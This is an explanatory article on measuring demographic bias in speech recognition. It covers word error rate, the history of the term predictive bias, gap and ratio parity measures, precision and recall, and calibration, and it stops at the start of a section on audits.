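# Predictive bias in speech recognition: what comparing error rates between demographic groups can and cannot show

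## How transcripts are scored and what predictive bias means

Predictive bias in speech recognition is a systematic difference in how well a system transcribes the speech of different groups, judged for a particular use of the transcripts. The speakers in a group may share a race, gender, age band, accent or first language. Researchers usually look for this bias by comparing the groups' error rates.

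A speech recogniser converts a sound recording into a string of words. Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, cuts the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart. A neural network trained on transcribed recordings then converts the sequence of windows into text. People use recognisers when they talk to a phone assistant, dictate a message or read automatic captions under a video. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, also lists legal dictation and aids for people who have difficulty typing or hearing. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, reports that recognisers are used in healthcare, recruitment and criminal justice.

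Some speech is much harder to transcribe than other speech. Jurafsky and Martin give rough error rates from around 2023 and 2024: 1.4% for cleanly recorded audiobooks, 5.8% for telephone calls between strangers, 16.2% for interviews with speakers of African American English, and 25.5% for dinner parties with distant microphones. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven live dictation systems in October and November 2026 on 73 English messages that one person read aloud in a quiet room. On default settings, the systems still had error rates of 6.9% to 13.6%, under strict scoring that counts "seven" for "7" as a mistake.

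### Word error rate

The rate in all these figures is the word error rate, or WER. Scoring starts from a reference transcript, the human transcript that stands for the right answer. A program lines up the machine's output with the reference and finds the smallest number of word changes that would turn one into the other. A change can be a substitution (a wrong word in place of the right one), a deletion (a missing word) or an insertion (an extra word). Write S, D and I for the numbers of each, and C for the number of correct words. Then, in the form that de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, use,

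$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{S + D + C}$$

The denominator is the length of the reference, because each of its words comes out right, wrong or missing. Insertions appear only on top.

Suppose a patient says "please move my appointment to Tuesday at nine" and the recogniser prints "please move appointment to Thursday at about nine". The alignment looks like this:

| Reference | please | move | my | appointment | to | Tuesday | at | – | nine |
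|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | please | move | – | appointment | to | Thursday | at | about | nine |
| Error | | | deletion | | | substitution | | insertion | |

Six words are correct and there is one error of each kind, so the WER is 3/8, or 37.5%. A word-by-word comparison without alignment would find five errors, because the missing "my" shifts every later word one place out of line until the inserted "about" shifts them back.

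The total number of errors in a transcript is less ambiguous than its breakdown into substitutions, deletions and insertions. If someone says "call back" and the machine prints "back soon", a scorer can count two substitutions, or a deletion of "call" and an insertion of "soon". Both readings give two errors, and *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) points out that the breakdown is not unique in general. Scoring programs settle such ties by giving each kind of error a weight and choosing the reading with the lowest total. Sclite, the scoring program of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an insertion or a deletion a weight of 3 and a substitution a weight of 4. It would therefore report a deletion and an insertion here (total 6) rather than two substitutions (total 8). Comparing two groups by their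 deletion rates alone depends more on such conventions than comparing their total WER does.

WER can exceed 100%, which happens exactly when insertions outnumber correctly recognised words. If a speaker says "yes" and the recogniser outputs "yes it is", there is one correct word and two insertions, so the WER is 200%. Ordinary mishearings can also push the WER for a single word above 100%. One recogniser turned "summer's" into "some of us", which a standard scorer counts as one substitution and two insertions. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) counts it as a single substitution, on the grounds that the three words are another reading of the same sounds.

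The extreme cases come from looping, when a recogniser keeps repeating the same words. De Oliveira and colleagues ran several recognisers on noisy speech that had been processed by noise-removal software, and recorded a word accuracy (1 minus WER) of −2061% for Whisper, which is a WER of 2161%. A few such outliers can dominate an average. For one version of Whisper, the correlation between the machine's accuracy and that of human listeners across recordings was 0.82 when the researchers treated every negative accuracy as zero, and 0.32 when they left the negative values in. A handful of loops in one speaker group could distort a comparison between groups in the same way.

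### The reference transcript

All of these counts depend on the reference, which people have to make. Speakers mumble, repeat themselves and run words together, so the transcriber must decide what to write. NIST's reference format lets the transcriber list alternatives, so that "what are" and "what're" both count as right. The transcriber can also mark a barely audible "the" as optional, so that a recogniser gets credit for including it and no penalty for leaving it out. Human transcripts also contain errors. NIST's *ASR Metrics*, a set of slides from about 2000, reports a WER of 10.3% for the human closed captions in one test collection.

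Sometimes two different references for the same recording are both correct. For each of their 106 English messages, Mansoor and colleagues kept the script and a second text of what the reader actually said, including repetitions and self-corrections. The two differed in 85 messages, by 453 of 10,776 words (4.2%). A recogniser that removes repetitions and self-corrections scores better against the script than against the second text. Someone dictating an email probably wants the script, but someone who stutters may not. Lin and colleagues warn that references without disfluencies can fail to capture how people who stutter want their speech to appear.

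If transcribers make more mistakes on one group's speech, some of the errors attributed to the speech recognition system are really theirs, and the measured gap between the groups includes them. Text standardisation, the cleaning of both transcripts before scoring, can also change the gap.

### Pooling words or averaging speakers

A group's WER also depends on how the scorer combines its speakers' results. The standard method divides the total errors over the whole test set by the total number of reference words. For example, if one speaker in a group of two says 900 words with 45 recognition errors (5%) and the other says 100 words with 30 errors (30%), the pooled WER is 75/1000, or 7.5%. The average of the two speakers' rates is 17.5%.

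Both numbers are correct, and they describe different things. The pooled rate is the number of errors per word of the group's speech, whoever said it. The average over speakers is what a person drawn at random from the group can expect, and that is closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether a system serves a group well. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, recommend averaging by speaker first:

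$$M(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{s \in G}\;\frac{1}{|U_s|}\sum_{u \in U_s}\mathrm{WER}(u)$$

Here G is the group, s a speaker in it, and U_s the set of that speaker's utterances. They average by speaker for two reasons. Otherwise, talkative speakers dominate the result, and a significance test that treats utterances by the same person as independent samples is invalid. But the formula's inner average gives a one-word utterance as much weight as a long sentence, so a 200% error rate on a single "yes it is" can inflate a speaker's score. Computing one error rate over all of a speaker's words, then averaging over speakers, avoids this.

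The choice between pooling all speakers' text and counting every speaker equally can change a conclusion. Muller and Roberts (2026), in *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR*, adapted an open recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, to Mandarin speakers with dysarthria, a condition that impairs control of the speech muscles. They measured the character error rate, which is WER counted over characters. When they pooled the text, adapting only the upper third of the layers that process the audio gave a lower error rate than adapting all of them. When every speaker counted equally, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Their study compared two versions of a system, but comparing two groups of speakers involves the same choice, whether the researcher subtracts one error rate from the other (the WER gap) or divides them (the WER ratio).

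### Where the term predictive bias comes from

The term "predictive bias" comes from educational testing. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination on grounds including race and sex, and the tests used by universities and employers soon came under scrutiny. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) credits the first quantitative definition of test bias to T. Anne Cleary in the 1960s. Cleary fitted one regression line to predict a later result, such as college grades, from test scores. Under her definition, a test is biased for a subgroup if the line's predictions for that subgroup are consistently too high or too low. She applied this to Black and white students at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence that the SAT, the US college entrance test, was biased. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students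 than they earned.

*Predictive Bias in Graduate Admissions Tests* (Swinton, 1981), a report for the test maker ETS, gives the definition of predictive bias later used in computing. A test used to predict a specific criterion for a particular population has predictive bias if it gives "systematically different predictions for subgroups" whose members are identical on that criterion. For example, if two groups of applicants would earn the same grades in graduate school but the test predicts better grades for one of them, the test has predictive bias.

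Cleary and Swinton approach the matter from opposite ends. Cleary's check takes people with the same score and looks at how they turn out, while Swinton's wording takes people who turn out the same and looks at what the test predicted. The two can disagree. In 1971 the psychologist Darlington wrote several such criteria as correlations between group membership A, test score R and actual result Y. Cleary's condition becomes

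$$\rho_{AR} = \rho_{AY} / \rho_{RY}$$

and the condition that group makes no difference to the score among people with the same result, which is close to Swinton's, becomes

$$\rho_{AR} = \rho_{AY} \times \rho_{RY}$$

Cleary's and Swinton's definitions of bias agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the result is unrelated to group. In speech recognition, word error rate (WER) corresponds to Swinton's definition because it starts from what the speaker said and counts the errors in the transcript. A reader who has only the transcript starts from the printed words, as in Cleary's definition, and can't tell whether the speaker said them.

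### From test scores to transcripts

Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, brought Swinton's definition into language technology and generalised it. They write Y for the true value of whatever a model predicts, Ŷ for the prediction, A for a human attribute such as age or dialect, and D for the population in question. The attribute may be continuous, so the definition no longer needs discrete groups. Predictive bias then takes two forms. An *outcome disparity* exists when the distribution of predictions differs from an ideal distribution that the researcher has specified for people with that attribute:

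$$Q(\hat{Y}_D \mid A_D) \nsim P(Y_D \mid A_D)$$

An *error disparity* exists when the error, ε = |Y − Ŷ|, has a different distribution for two values of the attribute:

$$Q(\varepsilon_D \mid A_i) \nsim Q(\varepsilon_D \mid A_j)$$

For a recogniser, Y is the reference transcript and Ŷ is the machine's transcript. One transcript can't be subtracted from another, so WER is used in place of ε. The formula concerns the whole distribution of errors, but a comparison of group WERs covers only the averages. Suppose all ten speakers in one group have a WER of 10%, while in another group nine speakers have 5% and one has 55%. Both groups average 10%, but there is still an error disparity by the formula, and the transcript for the speaker with 55% is mostly useless.

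An outcome disparity is harder to define for transcripts, because someone has to decide what the ideal output is. One possible example is the habitual "be" of African American English, as in "I be in my office at 7.30", meaning the speaker is usually there by then. A recogniser that transcribed this form much less often than speakers use it would have an outcome disparity, even if too few words were lost to change the WER much.

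Shah and colleagues trace the disparities to four origins:

- **Selection bias** arises when the people in the data differ from the people who will use the system. In their example, tools that label parts of speech do best on text by middle-aged white men, because such men wrote most of the *Wall Street Journal* articles that developers traditionally trained the tools on.
- **Label bias** lies in the answers that a model learns from. For speech this would include a transcriber who writes standard grammar over a dialect speaker's own.
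- **Overamplification** can occur with good data and good labels, when a model exaggerates a real difference. In one set of image captions, 58% of those with a person in a kitchen mentioned women, and models trained on the set predicted women 63% of the time.
- **Semantic bias** sits in embeddings, the numerical representations of words that many models share, for instance when "doctor" lies closer to male pronouns than to female ones.

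They also hold that predictive bias is a property of a model in a given application, following Swinton, who wrote that the same instrument may be biased in one use and unbiased in another. A recogniser might make equally few errors for two accents in dictation from a quiet office but far more errors for one of them over a call-centre telephone line. A WER comparison from the office would then be a poor guide to the difference in the call centre.

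The term "predictive bias" became narrower in speech recognition. Markl and McNulty (2022), in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, take it from Shah and colleagues but define it as a systematic error disparity between user groups, leaving out the part of the original definition that concerns outcomes. They attribute the disparity partly to the data. Developers trained commercial recognisers partly on recordings from their own customers, and African American English was under-represented in those recordings. This fits the racial gap in error rates that Koenecke and colleagues had measured in five companies' systems in 2020. Markl and McNulty recommend balanced data, because even a representative sample of a company's users reproduces the imbalance among those users.

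Markl and McNulty also describe a case that their narrower definition doesn't cover. HireVue, which sells automated screening of job interviews, trained its models on interviews with successful applicants. Such a system could make equal errors for every group and still reward a style of speaking that privileged applicants are much more likely to have learned.

### Quality-of-service harm

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) defines *quality-of-service harm* as the harm that occurs when algorithmic systems disproportionately underperform for groups of people along lines such as disability, ethnicity, gender identity and race. The harm can be alienation, extra work to get a product to perform as well as it does for others, or loss of the service or its benefits.

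Speakers who have learned to change their pronunciation for a machine may get a low WER because of that effort, so two groups can have equal error rates even when one works harder to be understood. Lin and colleagues call the harm service disparity and define it as lower "accuracy, reliability, or utility" for particular groups. Of these, only accuracy is close to what WER measures. They describe equal error rates as the field's earliest working notion of fairness, dominant from the mid-2010s and still common, and argue that it left the circumstances of use mostly unexamined, even where the rates were equal.

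Even as a measure of accuracy, WER is incomplete, because it weighs every error the same. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) gives the example of a recogniser that prints "Patricia" for "Patrick" and another that prints "playing". Both get the same score, though a reader is much more likely to guess the right name from "Patricia". Mansoor and colleagues describe a dictated message with eleven sentences of about equal length. A 9% WER could mean that about one word in eleven is wrong throughout the message, or that one whole sentence is missing and the other ten are perfect. Two of the systems they tested, Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe, had almost the same WER on quiet English, 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered English the rates were 34.7% and 8.8%, and nearly all of the difference came from words that Zoom's system left out.

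Researchers on educational tests reached a similar point in the mid-1970s. After a decade of competing statistical criteria for fairness, Petersen and Novick argued for treating it as a problem of maximising expected utility. For speech recognition, the question is whether equal word error rates show that a system is equally useful to each group of speakers.

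## Ways to define parity between groups

The simplest criterion of equal treatment is WER parity: every speaker group has the same word error rate. For any two groups g and g′,

$$\mathrm{WER}(g) = \mathrm{WER}(g')$$

Measured rates almost never match exactly, so a researcher who applies the criterion has to pick a tolerance. Raes, Lensink and Pechenizkiy (2024), in *Everyone deserves their voice to be heard*, did this for men and women:

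$$\frac{\max(\mathrm{WER}_{men},\ \mathrm{WER}_{women})}{\min(\mathrm{WER}_{men},\ \mathrm{WER}_{women})} \le 1+\varepsilon$$

They set ε at 25% after discussions with NPO, the Dutch public broadcaster, and proposed the test for checking whether a recogniser used for subtitling provides equitable utility.

Their own results from 2024 show the risk of using the test alone. They ran five sizes of Whisper on NPO's radio and television programmes. The medium-sized model had the lowest error rates, 28.2% for men and 22.3% for women, but failed the test with a ratio of 1.26. The largest model had a ratio of 1.14 and was the only size that passed on every type of programme, but its error rates were 71.4% for men and 62.6% for women, which makes its subtitles close to useless.

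On a separate set of read Dutch sentences, the medium model's error rate was 8.8% for men and 7.9% for women. The difference was statistically significant, meaning it would be unlikely to arise by chance alone, but it fell well inside the tolerance, which sets how large a difference must be to matter.

### Gap and ratio

The WER gap, in percentage points, is the number of extra errors per 100 spoken words that the worse-off group gets. Perfect parity means a gap of 0 and a WER ratio of 1, so the two measures agree there. Away from parity they can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company replaces its recogniser:

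| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| New system | 12% | 6% | 6 points | 2.0 |

Both groups' error rates have fallen, and the gap between them has narrowed, but their ratio has grown. The gap narrows whenever the worse-off group's rate falls by more errors per 100 words than the other group's, and here group A's fell by 18 and group B's by 14. The ratio grows whenever the worse-off group's rate falls by a smaller percentage, and here A's fell by 60% and B's by 70%.

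The gap and the ratio between two groups' error rates both shrink only when the worse-off group improves more in both percentage points and proportion. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports such a case, a repair to the speech model WavLM tested on accented English. The highest error rate of any accent group fell from 28.7% to 23.5% and the lowest from 16.1% to 14.9%. The gap fell from 12.6 to 8.6 percentage points and the ratio from 1.78 to 1.58, and no group got worse.

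Gaps tend to shrink as recognisers improve, because a gap can't be larger than the worse-off group's error rate, but ratios have no such limit. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on Fair-Speech, a set of recordings by US English speakers who reported their own ethnicity. With wav2vec2, an older model, the WER was 41.6% for Black speakers and 26.3% for White speakers. With Qwen3-ASR-1.7B it was 8.5% and 2.8%. Qwen is much fairer by the gap (5.7 points against 15.3), but wav2vec2 is fairer by the ratio (1.58 against 3.03). Speakers in both groups would probably still prefer Qwen, since its WER for Black speakers was about a third of wav2vec2's for White speakers. Ginjala and colleagues use the ratio as their main measure because it does not depend on the overall level of error, but they recommend publishing each group's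 error rate next to it.

Ratios have two further weaknesses. The first is that the result depends on whether the researcher counts errors or successes. In the example of the replaced recogniser, word accuracy (1 minus WER) went from 70% to 88% for group A and from 80% to 94% for group B. A's accuracy rose from 0.88 of B's to 0.94, so by this ratio the groups moved closer together. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* also reports that a current system, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, correctly answered 93.8% of spoken questions from General American speakers and 88.1% from speakers with a Mandarin accent. The second group's accuracy is 6% lower, but its wrong answers are 92% more frequent. The difference between the groups is 5.7 percentage points whether the researcher counts right or wrong answers.

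The other weakness is that a ratio becomes erratic when the best group has almost no errors. In tests by Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper-small had a WER of 1.0% for speakers whose first language was Filipino and 14.3% for those whose first language was French, a ratio of about 15. One more error per 100 words for the Filipino speakers would have roughly halved the ratio.

### More than two groups

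With several groups, researchers often report the ratio or gap between the worst and best error rates, which doesn't show which groups had those rates. On Fair-Speech, the worst-to-best ratio across seven ethnic groups was similar for Whisper-large-v3 (3.13) and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (3.03). Qwen's ratio compares Black speakers with White speakers, while Whisper's compares Black speakers (10.2%) with Asian speakers (3.3%). Whisper's error rate for White speakers was 9.4%, close to its rate for Black speakers.

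Another common measure compares each group with the whole dataset. Herron and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{Err}_{rel}(G) = 100 \times \frac{M(G) - M(D)}{M(D)}$$

where M(G) is the group's average WER and M(D) is the average for the dataset. The spread between the worst and best groups on this scale is their gap divided by the dataset mean. Herron and colleagues call this spread the "WER gap", a name that elsewhere means a plain difference in percentage points.

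The dataset mean depends on each group's share of the speakers. The new system in the example above has an error rate of 12% for group A and 6% for group B. If each group supplies half of the speakers, the mean is 9% and group A is 33% worse than average. If group A supplies 90% of the speakers, the mean is 11.4% and group A is only 5% worse than average, though neither group's error rate has changed. This measure can't be compared directly between studies with different mixes of speakers.

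Measures of dispersion use all the groups. Suppose one system has error rates of 10, 15, 15 and 20% for four groups, and another has 10, 10, 20 and 20%. Both have a worst-to-best gap of 10 points and a ratio of 2. The standard deviation across groups is 3.5 points for the first system and 5 for the second. Lin and colleagues also list the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. For n groups with mean error rate μ it is

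$$\mathrm{Gini} = \frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{g'} |\mathrm{WER}(g) - \mathrm{WER}(g')|}{2 n^2 \mu}$$

This gives 0.125 and 0.167 for the two systems. Like the ratio, it ignores the overall level of error, so error rates of 40, 60, 60 and 80% would also give 0.125. Lin and colleagues mention a family of welfare functions that do take the level into account and have an adjustable aversion to inequality. At one extreme the function adds up everyone's welfare, and at the other it counts only the worst-off group. The user has to state how much inequality to accept for a better average.

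### The 2025 comparison of measures

Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared several of these measures on the same recognisers. They trained models on about 430 hours of Dutch speech from native adults, and tested them on native children and teenagers, non-native teenagers and adults, and people over 65. They also tested the small version of Whisper, before and after further training on the Dutch recordings. For each group they calculated the difference and the relative difference in WER from a reference group, which was either the group with the lowest WER or the "norm" group, native adults like those in the training data. They averaged over the groups to get one score per system.

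One comparison in their results shows how far the choice of measure matters. The researchers improved a model by adding altered copies of the training recordings, sped up, slowed down or with modified spectra. These are the error rates for people talking to a machine, with the norm group's telephone conversations in the last row:

| Speakers | Original model | With altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Native children | 48.7% | 38.4% |
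| Native teenagers | 38.6% | 26.4% |
| Non-native teenagers | 58.2% | 50.5% |
| Non-native adults | 59.4% | 54.4% |
| Over-65s | 40.9% | 37.2% |
| Norm group | 23.7% | 19.9% |

Every group's error rate fell, but the average difference from the best group (native teenagers) rose from 13.2 to 18.7 points because the teenagers improved the most. The average difference from the norm group fell from 25.5 to 21.5 points. The relative difference from the best group doubled, from 0.34 to 0.71, and the relative difference from the norm group stayed at 1.08. A researcher could use the same figures to report that bias had increased, decreased or not changed, depending on the measure.

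Averaging signed differences can also hide large gaps, because positive and negative differences cancel out. Measured against the norm group, the untuned Whisper model had an overall bias of only 1.6 points on this speech, by far the lowest of the five systems. But it did 19.0 points worse on non-native adults than on the norm group and 13.5 points better on native teenagers, and these differences largely offset each other. The norm group's error rate was 54.1%. That group was also recorded in telephone conversations, while the others were talking to a machine, so the comparison mixes differences between speakers with differences between kinds of speech.

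Patel and colleagues recommend that researchers break error rates down by group and type of speech, and report the median and standard deviation as well as the average. To measure bias, they recommend a relative measure across all groups that uses the group with the lowest WER as the reference, since outsiders often don't know which speakers a model's training data favoured. They also recommend asking users, because bias, unlike transcription, has no ground truth to score against. In the table above, their recommended bias measure doubled even though results improved for every group. Their advice to publish each group's rates is more important, because readers can calculate the gaps and ratios from the rates but can't recover the rates from a single score.

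### Conditional parity

All the measures so far compare groups as they come, and groups usually differ in more than one way. Conditional parity requires equal error rates among speakers who are alike in other respects. If Z stands for those respects, such as noise, the text spoken, age or first language, then for every value z,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{WER} \mid G = a,\ Z = z] = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{WER} \mid G = b,\ Z = z]$$

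Herron and colleagues give the example of a test set in which, by chance, 1 man in 20 has Parkinson's disease but only 1 woman in 100. If the WER is 40% for anyone with Parkinson's and 10% for everyone else, men average 11.5% and women 10.3%. The recogniser satisfies conditional parity, and the 1.2-point gap comes entirely from who is in the test set.

The opposite can happen as well. Say a recogniser has these error rates:

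| | Quiet recordings | Noisy recordings | Share of recordings that are quiet | Overall WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8% | 20% | 50% | 14% |
| Group B | 10% | 26% | 75% | 14% |

The overall error rates are equal, but group B has a higher error rate in both quiet and noisy recordings. The overall rates match only because a larger share of group B's recordings are quiet.

Real comparisons have the same problem. On Fair-Speech, Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper-large-v3 had a WER of 8.2% for native English speakers and 3.8% for people whose first language was Mandarin. They attribute this result to ethnicity, because the native English speakers in the set were disproportionately Black or Native American. Herron and colleagues tested three older models on the same recordings and found much higher error rates for men than for women. When they compared only speakers who matched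 on the other recorded attributes, the differences by gender and age were no longer statistically significant, but the difference between Black and White speakers was significant.

The choice of variables in Z determines what the comparison measures. If poorer speakers have noisier recordings because they own cheaper phones, conditioning on noise leaves a real disadvantage out of the comparison. A developer who wants to know whether the model handles a group's voices worse should condition on noise. The unconditional comparison is more relevant to whether the product serves the group equally well, because people use the phone and the room they have. Each variable added to Z also leaves fewer speakers to compare, which makes the estimates less certain.

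### Statistical parity and predictive parity

The terms for these criteria come from research on classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, and speech researchers use some of them differently. In classification, statistical parity (or demographic parity) means that the classifier makes a positive decision equally often for each group. If a bank's model approves 60% of applicants in one group, it must approve 60% in the other, whether or not the applicants would repay. Statistical parity doesn't depend on which decisions are correct, whereas WER can't be calculated without a reference transcript. Herron and colleagues nevertheless write that the fairness metrics used in speech recognition correspond to statistical parity. The label makes sense only if errors are the outcome that should be equal across groups. Equal WER is closer to equal overall accuracy in a classifier.

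Predictive parity is a different criterion, and its name resembles that of predictive bias. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) defines it for a classifier f and a group G by comparing the group with everyone else:

$$P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=1,\ X \in G) = P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=1,\ X \notin G)$$

Predictive parity requires a classifier to have the same precision in each group, meaning that the same share of the people it flags really belong in the category. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, defended its product by arguing that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for Black and White defendants. Here too, the verdict depends on how large a gap the test tolerates. When *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* tested COMPAS, its strictest method certified a violation for African American defendants at a tolerance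 of 1 percentage point but not at 3.

Predictive parity, like Cleary's definition of test bias, compares outcomes between groups for cases with the same prediction. In speech recognition, it requires that a transcribed word be equally likely to have been said, whichever group the speaker belongs to.

### Precision and recall in a transcript

McCowan, Moore and colleagues (2005), in *On the Use of Information Retrieval Measures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, took precision and recall from research on search engines and applied them to transcripts. With C, S, D and I as in the WER formula, and N = C + S + D for the length of the reference,

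$$\text{recall } r = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{precision } p = \frac{C}{C + S + I}$$

Recall is the share of spoken words that the recogniser captured, and precision is the share of printed words that are right. A substitution lowers both, since the right word is missing and a wrong one is in its place. Write i = I/N for the insertions per reference word. Because S + D = N − C,

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N} = \frac{N - C + I}{N} = 1 - r + i$$

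So WER depends on recall and insertions, and precision does not appear in it. Suppose three groups each say 100 words and the recogniser makes ten errors for each group, all of one kind:

| Errors | Printed words | WER | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deletions | 90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 10 substitutions | 100 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 insertions | 110 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

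Word error rate (WER) parity holds when three groups each have a WER of 10%, even if one group's errors are all deletions, another's all substitutions and the third's all insertions. Every word in the first group's transcripts is correct, but only nine in ten are correct in the second group's. The third group's transcripts include every word the speakers said.

The converse fails too: equal precision and recall do not guarantee equal WER. From the definition of precision, substitutions and insertions together make up r/p − r errors per reference word. Substitutions can't exceed the words that recall leaves out, 1 − r. Putting these together gives

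$$\max\left(1 - r,\ \frac{r}{p} - r\right) \ \le\ \mathrm{WER}\ \le\ 1 - 2r + \frac{r}{p}$$

If a speaker says 100 words and the recogniser outputs 100 words, 90 of them correct, precision and recall are both 0.9. WER can still be anywhere from 0.10, if the recogniser substituted 10 words, to 0.20, if it dropped 10 words and inserted 10 others elsewhere.

A drawback of precision and recall is that, unlike WER, they depend on how the scorer classifies errors. In the earlier example, the speaker says "call back" and the transcript reads "back soon". If the scorer counts two substitutions, recall and precision are both 0. If the scorer counts a deletion and an insertion around a correct "back", both are 0.5. The WER is 100% either way.

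At high error rates, WER penalises invented words more than missing ones. A transcript that omits half of the words but has no other errors has a WER of 50%, while one that includes every word plus an equal number of invented ones has a WER of 100%. Morris (2003) objected to this imbalance in *An Information Theoretic Measure of Sequence Recognition Performance* and proposed a measure that McCowan and colleagues later showed to be recall multiplied by precision. Both transcripts score 0.5 on that measure. Judged by WER, a group whose transcripts contain as many invented words as spoken ones therefore appears to be served twice as badly as a group whose transcripts omit half of the words.

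The figures that Ginjala and colleagues publish are detailed enough to try this on real groups, since adding the insertion rate back to 1 − WER gives the recall. The accent rows come from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud, and the ethnicity rows from Fair-Speech:

| System and group | WER | Insertions per 100 words | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3, US accent | 7.5% | 1.0 | 93.5% |
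| Whisper-large-v3, Indian accent | 19.0% | 9.6 | 90.6% |
| Granite-Speech-8B, White speakers | 7.6% | 3.9 | 96.4% |
| Granite-Speech-8B, Black speakers | 12.1% | 2.6 | 90.5% |

For Whisper, the WER gap between the accents is 11.5 points and the recall gap is only 2.9. The model correctly transcribed nearly as large a share of the Indian-accented speakers' words, but it also inserted many words that nobody had said. Its precision works out to 83.5% on Indian-accented speech and at least 92.6% on US-accented speech. Much of the inserted text came from loops, with repetitions making up 43% of the 495 inserted words. A few bad recordings make the rate for Indian-accented speech very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.5% to 43.5%.

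For Granite, an IBM model, the WER gap is 4.5 points and the recall gap is 5.8. The WER gap is smaller because Granite inserted more words for White speakers, which raised their WER and offset part of their advantage in recall.

### Whom each criterion protects

Recall matters most to a speaker who wants to be heard, such as one whose voice assistant drops the word "not" or whose argument is half missing from a meeting transcript. Precision matters most to people who rely on the text, such as a doctor reading dictated notes or a journalist searching interviews for a quotation. But a false word can also hurt the speaker. Whisper-large-v3 transcribed one Indian-accented speaker's "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens", an error that is harmless in a test but could be serious in a police interview.

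Morris, Maier and Green (2004) point out in *From WER and RIL to MER and WIL* that WER measures the work it takes someone to restore the original text, which suits dictation better than most other uses. If two groups dictate the same number of words, WER parity means their transcripts need about the same number of corrections.

McCowan and colleagues describe other uses where the balance is different. Designers of a system that raises an alarm when it hears a keyword have to weigh missed alarms against false ones. For someone searching an archive of recordings, missing words may be worse than invented ones. They also show that precision and recall can differ by word. In one test on telephone speech, the recogniser caught every instance of "trial", but was right only 69% of the times it printed the word. For "university", precision was perfect and recall was 59%. An average over all words,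 whether WER or recall, would therefore be a poor guide to how well the recogniser transcribes a group's names or local place names.

### Confidence scores

Precision is an average over all printed words, but a reader may not have to treat them all alike. Many recognisers attach a confidence score to each word, and software can highlight the doubtful ones. The scores are useful if they are calibrated, meaning that of all the words with a score of 0.9, 90% are right. *On Modeling ASR Word Confidence* (2019) describes a way to convert raw scores into such probabilities, so that software that uses them keeps working when the recogniser changes. Calibration by group requires that for every group g and every score y,

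$$P(\text{word is correct} \mid \text{score} = y,\ G = g) = y$$

Without calibration parity, a confidence score can correspond to different accuracy in different groups, so transcripts with the same WER can differ in usefulness. Suppose that words with a confidence score of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time for one accent and 75% of the time for another. An editor who skips those words leaves 10 errors per 100 skipped words in the first speaker's transcript and 25 in the second's.

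Lin and colleagues review calibration by group for three speech tasks other than transcription. In speaker verification, where a system checks a claimed identity by voice, the scores became much less trustworthy for under-represented accents, even though the system's ability to tell speakers apart held steady. Calibration also varied with gender and age in detecting voice disorders, and across demographic groups in predicting depression and anxiety from speech.

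The evidence on transcription is less direct. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) measured the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any band of scores. On Common Voice, the gap was 47 percentage points for the recogniser's own word scores and 12 for a separate confidence model trained on recordings from that collection. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) found that confidence scores vary with the speaker's emotion, the length of the utterance and the recogniser. If scores are unreliable on unfamiliar speech, they may well be least reliable for accents that are rare in the training data, as they were in speaker verification. Confirming this would require comparing word scores by accent.

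Better calibration would not remove every difference. Lin and colleagues cite a 2016 theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, which shows that when a condition is more common in one group than in another, a score can't be calibrated within every group and also have equal error rates across groups at every threshold, unless it classifies every case perfectly. In a transcript, the condition is that a printed word is right, and precision is the share of printed words that are right. Where precision differs between accents, as it does for Whisper-large-v3, a developer can offer scores that mean the same thing for every accent, or highlighting with the same error detection and false alarm rates for every accent, but generally not both.

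## Audits of natural and deployed speech

An audit runs recordings of real speakers through an existing recogniser and compares the groups' error rates. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, a model for later audits, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews that linguists had recorded to study how Americans talk. The interviews with Black speakers came from a collection of African American English recorded in Princeville (a rural community in North Carolina), Rochester (New York) and Washington, DC. The interviews with white speakers came from a Californian collection recorded in Sacramento and rural Humboldt County.

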